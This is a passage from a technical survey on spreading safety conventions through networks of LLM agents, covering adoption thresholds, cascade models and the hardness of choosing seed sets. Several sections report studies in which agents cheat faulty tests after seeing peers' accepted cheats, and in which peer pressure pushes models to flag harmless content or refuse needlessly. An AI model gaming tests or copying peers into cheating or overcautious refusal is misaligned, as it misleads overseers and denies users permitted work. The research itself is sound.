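Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used this shortcut on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They gave the agent a forecast, such as 22°C in Boston the next day, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. A forecast suited the experiment because the model could not look up the answer, the question was not a moral one, and raising the forecast temperature made the claim less plausible.

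The curves were S-shaped. A few peers made little difference, but as more were added the probability rose steeply and then levelled off. Banerjee and Moghaddas define the threshold as the number of peers at which the probability crosses one half, interpolating between whole numbers. For Qwen and a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 when the peers were professional meteorologists and 9.4 when they were people known for spreading rumours.

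The agent's standing instructions mattered even more. Agents with a "credulous" persona accepted even implausible forecasts after one peer had, while "hardened" and "skeptical" agents never accepted any, however many peers did. Background knowledge also changed the threshold, as agents needed more peers to have accepted 22°C before they did if their prompt mentioned a record heat wave. A threshold therefore depends on the combination of agent, message and source, so a seeder can't measure it for one convention and reuse it for another.

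Agents that never adopt a convention from their neighbours are a serious problem for seeding, because every target set must contain all of them, and until the seeder converts them they hold back every agent that observes them. Operators who instruct their agents to be sceptical, as a defence against manipulation, may also be preventing them from adopting safety conventions this way.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three forecasts, three kinds of source and three personas. Adding up a separate effect for each factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80 percent in Mistral's. If this holds more widely, a seeder could measure each factor separately and add the effects instead of testing every combination. A single underlying pattern, which they interpret as how well the forecast fits what the agent already believes,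 accounted for 98 percent of the variation for Qwen and 96 percent for Mistral. The 98 percent figure is less striking than it sounds, because the analysis used a table with three rows, which can contain at most three patterns.

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found that agents' responses to their neighbours followed S-shaped curves, with thresholds that depended on the topic, its framing and the direction of the change. Near the bottom of such a curve, a second adopting neighbour can raise an agent's chance of adopting by more than the first did, which matters for methods that choose seeds one at a time.

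Banerjee and Moghaddas never varied the number of peers. When they simulated networks, they converted each agent's share of believing neighbours into a count out of ten, which assumes that only the fraction matters. An agent with one believer among two neighbours therefore received the same prompt as one with five among ten.

### Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed count

Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested that assumption in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They instructed the model mistral:7b to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and showed it one of four political posts (two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights). The prompt said that the agent follows k accounts and that m of them supported the post, and the agent answered YES or NO to resharing it. They ran 200 queries for each combination of m and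 k, with 147 values of k between 1 and 155, or about two million queries per post.

The agent's response depended on its total number of contacts as well as the fraction of them sharing. When 2 of 10 contacts shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01, but when 20 of 100 did, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The table shows the fraction at which the agent becomes more likely than not to share, and the number of contacts this represents.

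| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | 12–18 |

A fixed fraction of 0.3 would require about 46 of 152 contacts to adopt, which is several times too many, and a fixed count of six or seven would be too few. So an agent that observes many others needs more adopters than one that observes few, but a smaller share of its neighbours. If the same is true on Moltbook, its prolific commenters are much easier to convert than a threshold of 2/5 implies.

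Baumann and Starnini also review the evidence on people, which is mixed. Among Skype users, the fraction of contacts needed for adoption did not appear to depend on how many contacts a person had. On Twitter, people with many contacts were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. The model's behaviour is compatible with the Twitter result, since each sharing contact counts for less when an agent has many contacts.

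The content of the post mattered mainly when the agent had few contacts. When one of its three contacts shared the post, the agent shared the gun-rights post with probability 0.82 and the other three posts with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.23. When the agent had 20 contacts, the four posts had similar thresholds. The wording of a safety convention may therefore matter most for agents with one or two neighbours, which are very common on Moltbook.

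### Turning the curve back into thresholds

An agent that adopts the convention with probability 0.2 or 0.5 doesn't have a threshold in the ordinary sense. But Baumann and Starnini show that the threshold model still applies if the agent has no memory of its earlier decisions.

In their simulations, an agent decides each time the number of its sharing neighbours rises, and once it shares it never goes back. If three neighbours share at once, it decides three times, at m = 1, 2 and 3. Every decision is a separate query, so the probability that it declines all of them is the product of the probabilities that it declines each one. The probability that it has adopted by the time m neighbours have is one minus that product:

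F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)).

Baumann and Starnini call F the effective response. Take an agent with three neighbours and invented values of f of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Adopting neighbours, m | f(m,3) | Probability of having declined every time | F(m,3) | Increase in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

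A second agent draws a threshold once, at the start, and keeps it. The threshold is 1 with probability 0.20, 2 with probability 0.40 and 3 with probability 0.16, as in the last column, and the agent never adopts with the remaining probability of 0.24. If this agent has not adopted at one neighbour, which happens with probability 0.80, its chance of adopting at two is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. If it has not adopted at two either, its chance at three is 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. These are the original values of f, so the two agents behave identically. In general, the hidden threshold equals m with probability F(m,k) − F(m − 1,k).

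This makes the theory of cascades usable again. In the example, f falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when the third neighbour adopts, which violates the assumption of a monotone response, but F can never fall. Baumann and Starnini measured such dips in f for agents with many contacts. Because the thresholds stay fixed once drawn, the order in which agents act still doesn't affect the result. A seeder can draw a threshold for every agent, simulate the cascade and repeat this thousands of times without querying the model again.

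In the example, 24 percent of agents would not adopt even if all their neighbours had. The seeder cannot tell in advance which agents these will be, so the only way to guarantee full adoption is to seed everyone. A more sensible goal is adoption by an expected share of the population, such as 90 percent.

Small probabilities also add up under the formula. An agent that adopts with probability 0.2 at every count has a 0.59 probability of having adopted by the time four neighbours have. For agents with many neighbours, 200 queries per condition are therefore too few at the low end of the curve. If the agent declines all 200 times, the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability of adopting still extends up to 0.015. Over 100 successive counts, a probability of 0.015 gives a 78 percent chance of adoption, while a probability of zero gives none.

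The result assumes that each agent's decisions are independent. An agent that remembers declining may decline again to stay consistent. Hidden differences between agents have a similar effect. Suppose half the agents adopt as soon as one neighbour does and half never adopt. A seeder who samples agents at random would measure f = 0.5 at every count, and the formula would predict 87.5 percent adoption after three neighbours, but only 50 percent would adopt. Agents with different standing instructions therefore need separate curves.

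The number of decisions also matters. An agent may receive ten instructions without a record before another neighbour adopts the convention, and if it decides afresh each time, the factor 1 − f(m,k) appears in the product ten times. F describes only how agents take up a convention, so a separate curve is needed to describe whether they keep it.

### Predicting the tipping point

With F in hand, a seeder can estimate how many random seeds a cascade needs. Baumann and Starnini use a mean-field theory, which replaces the actual network with an average one and assumes that an agent's neighbours adopt independently of one another. Let s be the fraction of agents that are seeds, and y the probability that an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has adopted by the time the cascade ends. That agent is either a seed or has responded to its other neighbours, so

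y = s + (1 − s) × A(y),

where A(y) is the average of F(m,k) when each of the agent's other k − 1 neighbours has adopted with probability y. The average gives more weight to agents with many neighbours, because more links lead to them. The cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the smallest y that solves the equation.

Suppose every agent is like the one in the table. It has two other neighbours. The probability that exactly one of them has adopted is 2y(1 − y), and F is then 0.2. The probability that both have adopted is y², and F is then 0.6. This gives A(y) = 0.4y + 0.2y². If 10 percent of agents are seeds, the smallest solution is y ≈ 0.16. Repeating the calculation with all three neighbours, we find that the cascade stops when about 20 percent of agents, including the seeds, have adopted.

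A very small group of seeds can start a large cascade if each adopter produces more than one new adopter on average. A new adopter exposes k − 1 further agents, each of which responds to a single adopter with probability F(1,k), so the average of (k − 1) × F(1,k) along links must exceed 1. In the example, this average is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. On Baumann and Starnini's sparsest network, where agents had two contacts on average, it was 0.79 for the gun-rights post and at most 0.33 for the others. Only the gun-rights post had a sudden jump in adoption on that network, when about 1.6 percent of agents were seeds.

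On denser networks, the final share often jumps at a particular seed fraction even when this test fails, because agents that ignore one adopter may respond to several. Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the seed fraction at which the cascade reaches half the agents. They compared the theory with simulations of 1,000 agents in which the model itself made every decision. On a random network with five contacts per agent, the tipping seeds for the four posts ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 percent in the simulations and from 5.8 to 21.1 percent in theory. On a network with large hubs, they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 percent in the simulations and from 4.4 to 13.3 percent in theory.

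This agreement is impressive but, as Baumann and Starnini point out, expected. Their agents see only the post, m and k, and the curve records all three, so the prediction has little room for error. Deployed agents see much more. The prediction fails badly without k, which is the more informative result.

To show this, Baumann and Starnini averaged the curves for all the values of k that occur in a network and gave every agent the average curve. On the network with hubs, the most unequal of the three, the predicted final share was then off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points across the seed fractions they tried, depending on the post, and was usually too high. About 71 percent of agents on that network had only three to five contacts. But the average gave each value of k the same weight, so values of ten or more made up 94 percent of it, though only 11 percent of agents had that many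 contacts. These well-connected agents need a smaller fraction of their contacts to convert them, so the average made every agent look easy to convert.

Part of this error comes from using an unweighted average of the curves. When Baumann and Starnini weighted each curve by how often a link leads to an agent with that many contacts, the error on the same network fell to between 4 and 15 points. No average removed the error, and no simple correction would, because some predictions are too high and others too low. For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, the unweighted average predicted up to 50 points too little adoption.

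The results were even worse when Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve for 155 contacts. When they matched agents to the curve by the fraction of contacts who had adopted, seeding only 0.5 percent of agents led half the population to adopt on every network. The post hardly spread beyond the seeds when they matched by the number who had adopted instead. A seeder who borrows a curve from an experiment with groups of a fixed size could overestimate or underestimate the spread in the same way.

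The number of measurements needed to cover every k grows with the square of the largest number of neighbours. Fitting a formula to a sample of situations may take fewer. El and colleagues did this in *Physics of Agents* (2026), using a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each agent tends to change its opinion to reduce the social pressure on it. The fitted model predicted how agents would behave on questions and kinds of network that were not used in the fitting.

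### Unanimous groups

Most research on conformity covers only a small part of the adoption curve. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch had volunteers judge the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers gave wrong answers 2.8 percent of the time against one actor, 12.8 percent against two and 33.3 percent against three, and larger groups had no further effect. These are values of f(1,1), f(2,2) and f(3,3), which show how people respond when everyone around them agrees. An agent's neighbours rarely all follow a spreading convention until late in the cascade.

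*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports a similar experiment on six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a word it chose less often. When the model sometimes produced that word unprompted, one participant raised the rate at which it chose the word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. The effect was close to its full size by five participants. It may have been by three, as with Asch's volunteers, but the experiment did not include groups of three or four.

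If the group chose a word with a very different meaning, the models did not follow it, whatever the group's size. Seeding more agents may therefore not be enough to spread a convention that the others treat as unreasonable. A seeder might do better to start with a convention close to what the agents already do and extend it later.

An agent's response also depends on who its neighbours are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models by showing them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent if they reasoned before answering. Soffer and colleagues then assigned the model and its peers to "Group Blue" or "Group Green", without explaining what the groups meant. The models followed peers from their own group 16.4 percent of the time and peers from the other group 4.2 percent of the time.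 They were also less likely to follow peers from a different model family. In the linear threshold model, this means arrows between groups have smaller weights, so a convention may not spread easily from one firm's agents to another's, even where they observe each other. Most of the differences between groups and between model families disappeared when the models reasoned first.

One dissenter also affected the models differently from people. When one other person gave the right answer, Asch's volunteers erred about 5.5 percent of the time instead of 32 percent. Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit for the models when the dissenter belonged to the same group as the majority.

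How far an agent moves seems to depend more on the agent itself than on the neighbour it observes. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired seven open-weight models on classification tasks and showed each one its partner's opposing answer and explanation. The size of the shift varied about twice as much with the model receiving the answer as with the model giving it. A seeder with a limited budget should therefore start by measuring one response curve for each model that has to adopt the convention. How consistently a model answered was a poor predictor of how hard it was to persuade. Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time for 99.95 percent of the items in one task, but was among the easiest models to persuade. In 7 to 15 percent of exchanges, the model became more committed to its own answer.

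De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied group size directly in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). They had agents choose between equally good options, and found that how strongly the agents followed the majority depended on the model and the size of the group. Beyond a critical size, which differed between models, the agents no longer reached agreement. Baumann and Starnini see their own result as consistent with this, but the two effects are different. A weaker tendency to follow the majority flattens the curve but need not lower the fraction at which adoption becomes more likely than not.

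### Current models and safety-relevant behaviour

The two detailed sets of curves come from Qwen2.5-3B and versions of Mistral-7B, which are small and, as of late 2026, old. None of the studies here varies both m and k systematically on a frontier model, but several vary the number or behaviour of peers in tasks where safety is at stake.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and instructed them not to cheat. The agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied how many cheats the record listed as accepted.

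| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example accounted for most of the effect, so these results show no sign of the slow start of an S-shaped curve. Claude Opus 5.5, in contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An average curve for a population that mixes these models would not describe any of them.

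These experiments show harmful behaviour spreading, but a safety convention has to spread against it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested the influence of both honest and cheating peers. It placed 1,260 agents running seven current models in teams with a teammate whose messages were scripted. The agents cheated 62.9 percent of the time when this teammate was silent, 66.2 percent when it said it had cheated, and 55.7 percent when it said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it. So one honest example had at least as much effect as one bad example. Peers influenced only the models that already cheated some of the time but not always.

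In Ozer and colleagues' study, the teammate only described its cheating in a chat message, while Vaid's agents saw working code that the system had accepted. This may explain why cheating spread much more easily in Vaid's experiments. A safety convention may likewise spread better if agents can see that it works. But Vaid also found that 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none who saw an empty record. If agents that refuse unrecorded instructions keep missing their deadlines, their neighbours may learn to accept such instructions.

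Models also seem more likely to follow their peers towards caution than away from it. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) asked six open models whether content was safe, then showed them the verdicts of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed with a model, it switched to "unsafe" 75.3 percent of the time and to "safe" only 16.8 percent. The effect grew gradually with the number of peers. In four of these models, one peer calling harmless content unsafe raised the share of wrongly changed verdicts by about 12 points, and with six peers the share reached 96 percent. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12 and 58 percent of its correct verdicts on harmless content, depending on the dataset.

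*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in newer models. GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models estimated a company's reserves, and a human colleague then objected without giving evidence. When a colleague of equal rank said the estimate was too low, the models moved to a higher, more conservative one in 19 percent of trials, compared with 4 percent when nobody objected. When a colleague or a superior said it was too high, the models lowered it in only 10 of 538 trials.

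This is encouraging for conventions of refusal, though agents may also start refusing harmless requests. But it comes from tasks in which agents lost nothing by being cautious. An agent that refuses an instruction may fail its task, and Vaid's results suggest that the prospect of passing can be a strong incentive not to refuse. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) also reports that information about peers can greatly raise or lower compliance. In some models, for example, compliance rose substantially when the prompt mentioned that a peer company had been fined.

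### Testing the curve before relying on it

A basic check is to include neighbours who do nothing. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the models wrongly flagged 36.4 percent of harmless items when they answered alone and 56.5 percent when asked again with six peers who abstained. Comparing the first figure with the result for six disapproving peers would therefore overstate the effect of the peers' verdicts, because part of the difference comes from the second question and the mere mention of peers.

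The curve should also hold under small changes in wording. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty, but 30 of 68 did so after Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Such a shift means the prompt accounts for much of the behaviour, so the seeder should copy the wording that agents see in deployment. Reversing the order of the answers also helps.

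A high value of f(0,k) is another warning, because the seeder may be measuring what the model does regardless of its neighbours. If the model starts near 100 percent, its neighbours have little room to affect it, so a flat curve does not show whether it follows them.

When mistral:7b declined to take a position five times in a row, Baumann and Starnini recorded a YES or NO at random. This avoids favouring either answer, but it pulls f towards one half wherever refusals are common. The effective response then accumulates these artificial adoptions. It is safer to report refusals separately and calculate the cascade twice, counting them once as adoption and once as rejection.

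The most demanding test is a small live cascade. The seeder connects twenty or thirty real agents, converts a few and compares how far the convention spreads with what the curve predicts. If it spreads further than predicted, agents may be responding to something the measurement left out, such as the reasons their neighbours give. Even in Baumann and Starnini's tightly controlled simulations, the post about defunding the police spread at slightly lower seed fractions than its measured curve implied, and they do not explain why. A seeder who finds a gap in either direction should measure again with more of the agents' real context in the prompt, and should also add seeds if the live cascade fell short.

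## Why the smallest seed set is hard to find

The map of who observes whom and each agent's threshold fully determine the smallest target set, but finding it is still hard. The difficulty is clearest when every agent waits for all its neighbours to adopt the convention first. Suppose for now that any two linked agents observe each other.

### When every agent waits for all its neighbours

If two linked agents are both unseeded, each waits for the other and neither ever adopts. A target set must therefore contain at least one agent from every linked pair. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cover. Every vertex cover is also a target set, because each unseeded agent has only seeds as neighbours and adopts in the first round.

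Finding the smallest vertex cover is a classic NP-hard problem. An efficient algorithm for finding the smallest target set could solve it on any network if each agent's threshold were set to its degree, so finding the smallest target set is NP-hard too. The proof is Chen's, and Shen (2010) presents it in *On the Approximability of Influence in Social Networks*, a set of slides on Chen's paper.

In the network of six agents from two firms, every agent has three neighbours. If each agent needs all three to adopt first, at most one agent per firm can go unseeded, because colleagues are linked and two unseeded colleagues would each need the other to adopt first. The smallest target set has four members, for example everyone except A1 and B2. When each agent needed only two adopting neighbours, two seeds were enough.

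Finding the smallest seed set can remain hard even when thresholds are low. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (Chiang, Huang and colleagues, 2011) lists earlier proofs of NP-hardness for agents that follow the majority of their neighbours, for agents that all need the same number of adopting neighbours (three or more), and for agents that need at most two.

### Breaking every ring

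Now suppose each agent adopts the convention once all but one of its neighbours have. In a group without seeds, no member ever adopts if each has at least two neighbours in the group. A ring of linked agents is such a group, and every such group contains a ring, because someone who walks from member to member without going straight back along the same link must eventually return to an agent already visited. A target set is therefore any set that contains at least one agent from every ring. This is called a feedback vertex set, and finding the smallest one is also NP-hard.

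The six-agent network with a threshold of two is an instance of this problem. Seeding A1 and B2 leaves the other four agents in a chain (A2, A3, B3, B1) with no ring, so everyone adopts. Seeding A1 and B1 instead leaves the other four in a ring, and none of them adopts.

Feige and Kogan (2019) note in *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations* that the pattern continues when each agent can do without k of its neighbours. Removing the seeds must then leave a network in which every group of agents has a member with at most k neighbours in that group.

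On Moltbook, observation mostly runs one way. If agents there adopted the convention only after everyone they observe had adopted it, the spread could be blocked only by loops in which each agent observes the next. The seed set would therefore need at least one agent from every loop, and finding the smallest such set is also NP-hard.

### Why some cases are easy to approximate

A seeder who can't find the smallest vertex cover can still find one at most twice as large. The seeder picks any link with no seed at either end, seeds both ends, and repeats until no such link remains. The chosen links share no agents, and every vertex cover must contain at least one end of each, so even the smallest cover has at least half as many members as the seed set. In the six-agent network, the seeder might pick the links A1–A2, A3–B3 and B1–B2 and seed all six agents, although four would be enough. Bazgan,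 Chopin and colleagues (2014) note in *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* that it is hard to guarantee a cover less than 1.36 times the smallest size. An efficient algorithm can also find a feedback vertex set at most twice the smallest size.

This works because each uncovered link requires another seed, and seeding both ends wastes at most one. In the general problem, a blocking group may have 500 members. At least one of them must be a seed, but seeding them all could waste 499. The seeder also can't easily judge progress. *On Approximating Target Set Selection* (Charikar, Naamad and Wirth, 2016) points out that one seed may have a negligible effect until several others are in place.

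For the general problem, Feige and Kogan give the best known approximation factor, about n/log n, where n is the number of agents. To achieve it, the seeder divides the agents into log₂ n groups of equal size, tests all n combinations of groups as seed sets, and keeps the smallest that works. At least one must work, because one combination contains every group with a member of the smallest target set, and extra seeds do no harm. With 10,000 agents, there are about 13 groups of 770, so the method may return 2,310 seeds when three would have been enough.

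### Chen's theorem

Chen proved a limit on how far any efficient algorithm can improve on this. For every fixed ε > 0, no efficient algorithm approximates the smallest target set within a factor of

O(2^(log^(1−ε) n)),

unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that runs in time n^polylog(n). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check, and polylog(n) means a fixed power of log n. Such an algorithm would be slower than an efficient one but far faster than trying every solution, and most researchers doubt that one exists for every problem in NP.

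As n increases, this factor eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n but stays below every fixed power of n. For a million agents and base-2 logarithms, the expression is about 22 at ε = 0.5 and 28,000 at ε = 0.1. These values only illustrate the formula, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows and leaves out a constant multiplier. A wide gap remains between Chen's factor and n/log n. Feige and Kogan call it a major open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a factor of n^δ for some constant δ below 1.

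The smallest seed set is hard to find even when thresholds are simple. According to Shen's slides, the theorem still holds when every agent has a threshold of exactly two, and when every agent needs half its neighbours, rounded up, to have adopted. It also holds when thresholds are at most two and no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The problem stays hard if the seeder accepts partial adoption, because the theorem holds for any fixed share of the population, such as the 90 percent a seeder might aim for when some agents never respond.

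The majority version shows that the form of the thresholds matters little. Suppose an agent needs eight of its ten neighbours. Adding six dummy neighbours that observe only this agent gives it 16 neighbours, so eight is exactly half. If it needs only three, Chen adds four dummies, raises its threshold to seven of 14, and connects the dummies to one extra agent. Seeding that agent converts the four dummies, so three real neighbours are again enough. The change adds at most one seed to the network's smallest target set, however many agents need dummies.

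Later work weakened the assumption. Charikar and colleagues note that a result of Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra implies that no efficient algorithm can achieve Chen's factor unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. Feige and Kogan proved the same for networks in which every agent has exactly three neighbours and a threshold of one or two. The problem is hard to approximate in these networks only when the thresholds are mixed, because an efficient algorithm finds the smallest target set if they are all one or all two.

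### How one missing pair stops the cascade

Chen's proof starts from a problem about choosing representatives. Several departments each have a list of candidates, and some candidates know candidates in other departments. Certain pairs of departments have to cooperate, which they can do if a chosen representative from one knows a chosen representative from the other. The task is to choose as few representatives as possible so that every required pair can cooperate.

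Chen turns this into a seeding problem with four layers of agents.

1. Each candidate becomes an agent.
2. Each pair of candidates who know each other becomes an agent that adopts once both candidates have.
3. Each required pair of departments becomes an agent that adopts once any acquainted pair between them has.
4. Every agent in a final layer adopts only when all the department pairs have, and a candidate that is not a seed adopts only when the entire final layer has.

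The final layer adopts only once the seeds enable every required pair of departments to cooperate, and it then converts everyone else. If even one pair is missed, the final layer and the remaining candidates never adopt, so a seed set that enables 99.9 percent of the pairs may convert only a small part of the network.

Chen prevents adoption from spreading backwards by giving the links between layers very different strengths. A link of strength s is a bundle of s intermediate agents, each of which adopts once the agent at either end has adopted. For an input of size N, each agent in the second layer represents a pair of candidates and needs 2N⁵ adopting neighbours. Each of its two candidates supplies N⁵, but the department pair above it supplies only N⁴. Seeding a second-layer agent can replace seeding its two candidates, so the smallest target set can be half the size of the smallest set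 of representatives, but no smaller.

The proof that the representatives problem is hard to approximate relies on an earlier amplification step, which uses a theorem by Ran Raz. It begins with puzzles for which no efficient algorithm can tell whether all the constraints can hold together or at most, say, 99 percent of them. Combining t copies into one puzzle that counts as solved only if every copy is right amplifies a small error rate. If the copies were independent, a success rate of 99 percent on one copy would fall to 0.7 percent on 500. A solver can coordinate its answers across copies, so they aren't independent, but Raz proved that the success rate still falls exponentially as t grows. The combined puzzle is much larger, with t copies of a puzzle of size n producing one of size about n^t. To reach Chen's factor, t has to grow with a power of log n, which is why the original theorem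 involves algorithms that run in time n^polylog(n).

### When a few seeds would be enough

A seeder who expects to need only k seeds can try every set of k agents, but a network of n agents has about n^k such sets when k is small. An algorithm with a running time of f(k) × n^c, with the same c for every k, would be much better, because its running time might grow very fast with k but would grow only moderately with n. Computer scientists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, and call the class of these problems FPT.

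Bazgan and colleagues proved that no algorithm with such a running time can guarantee an approximation factor that depends only on k, however fast that factor grows, unless FPT equals W[P], a class that contains it and that most researchers think is larger. So, if the two classes differ, no such algorithm can keep to a fixed limit for each k on networks of every size, even if the limit is a trillion seeds when five would suffice. The result also holds for majority thresholds and for thresholds of at most two.

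Bazgan and colleagues' proof builds logic circuits out of agents. An agent that needs all its inputs to adopt before it does acts as an AND gate, and an agent that needs only one acts as an OR gate. The smallest target set then corresponds to the fewest inputs that switch on the circuit's output. Seeding the output directly would bypass the inputs, so the proof uses n + 1 copies of the circuit, all sharing the same n inputs. With fewer than n seeds, at least one copy has no seed among its gates, so its output adopts only if the inputs switch it on.

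### Populations that need a strict majority

The smallest seed set is easier to approximate when every agent needs more than half its neighbours to adopt the convention before it does. Feige and Kogan state that an efficient algorithm can then guarantee a seed set within a factor proportional to Δ of the smallest possible size, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

Counting the links between adopters and non-adopters gives such a factor. When an agent adopts, more than half its links already lead to adopters, so the count falls by at least one. With s seeds, the count starts at Δs or less and cannot fall below zero, so at most Δs other agents can adopt. A target set must therefore contain at least n/(Δ + 1) agents, so seeding the entire population uses at most Δ + 1 times as many seeds as necessary. In the six-agent network with a threshold of two, the bound is 6/4,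 so at least two seeds are necessary, which is the true minimum.

If agents have at most ten neighbours and adopt the convention only once a strict majority of those neighbours have, a population of 1,000 requires at least 91 seeds. The problem is easier to approximate in this case only because no small seed set exists.

The argument fails if agents need only half their neighbours, because the count may then stay the same when an agent adopts. For example, one seed can convert a whole ring of agents that each need one of their two neighbours. The argument also fails if thresholds are high only on average. Feige and Kogan prove that no constant-factor approximation is then achievable, even when every agent has at most five neighbours and a threshold of two. Their proof assumes the unique games conjecture, which is that certain constraint puzzles are hard to solve even approximately.

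When it had 20 or more contacts, the language model that Baumann and Starnini tested switched once well under half of them had switched. A population of such agents would probably need fewer seeds, but the guarantee for strict-majority thresholds would not apply to it.

### Hidden dense groups

Charikar and colleagues rule out a much larger factor, n^(1/2 − ε), under a different kind of assumption. In a random network of a million agents, each with about 1,000 neighbours, a member of a random group of 1,000 agents has only about one neighbour inside the group. If somebody secretly chooses such a group and adds links until each member has about 30 neighbours inside it, the added links are hard to notice among each member's 1,000 or so other links.

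According to the planted dense subgraph conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of network apart noticeably better than by guessing. The conjecture applies when agents have about n^α neighbours and the hidden group has k ≤ √n members, each with about k^β neighbours inside the group, where β is less than α.

Suppose every agent has the same constant threshold, large enough for the estimates to hold. If there is no hidden group, the seeder needs roughly 1,000 seeds to convert everyone within a fixed number of rounds. If there is a hidden group, about 30 seeds inside it convert the rest of the group in two rounds, and the group then converts everyone else in two more. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 20 of the minimum would therefore detect whether there is a hidden group, which contradicts the conjecture.

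Charikar and colleagues then hide a smaller group inside the first, another inside that one, and so on. With these groups, the network needs fewer seeds, while the network without hidden groups still needs about √n, so the gap approaches √n. They remove the limit on rounds by linking copies of the network, one for each round.

Recent work gives no sign that the conjecture has been refuted. The problem of telling dense networks from random ones goes back to *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010). *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses an unproved heuristic to predict how long algorithms need to find larger hidden groups, but does not cover the small groups relevant here. Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of finding a hidden clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering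 planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) concerns cliques of about √n members, which efficient algorithms could already find. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) still assumes that much smaller cliques are hard to detect. Refuting the conjecture or this assumption would not affect Chen's theorem.

### Treewidth

The smallest seed set is easier to find in a network that resembles a tree, because the seeder can work through the network piece by piece. Treewidth measures how closely a network resembles a tree. To calculate it, the seeder covers the network with overlapping sets of agents, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Any two linked agents must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth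 is the smallest width of any arrangement.

A tree has treewidth 1, because each bag only needs to contain the two ends of a link. A ring has treewidth 2, and a network of n agents that all observe one another has treewidth n − 1. For the six-agent network, three bags in a row are enough: {A1, A2, A3, B1}, {A2, A3, B1, B2} and {A3, B1, B2, B3}. Each bag has four members, so the width is 3, the smallest possible for this network.

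Ben-Zwi, Hermelin and colleagues, in *Treewidth Governs the Complexity of Target Set Selection*, gave an algorithm that finds the smallest target set in time n^O(w) on networks of treewidth w. This is efficient for any fixed w, but the exponent grows with w. They also proved, under an assumption, that the exponent could not be much smaller: no algorithm could run in time f(w) × n^o(√w), where o(√w) means an exponent that grows more slowly than √w. Other researchers later raised the excluded exponent to o(w/log w) under the same assumption, which turned out to be false in October 2026.

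### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption about how long it takes to solve 3SAT. In 3SAT, we are given n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", and must decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. ETH states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time O(2^(εn)). This is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and researchers used it to estimate how slow an exact algorithm must be.

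OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic independently reported another later that month, as Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recounts. AI systems found both. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n/√log n).

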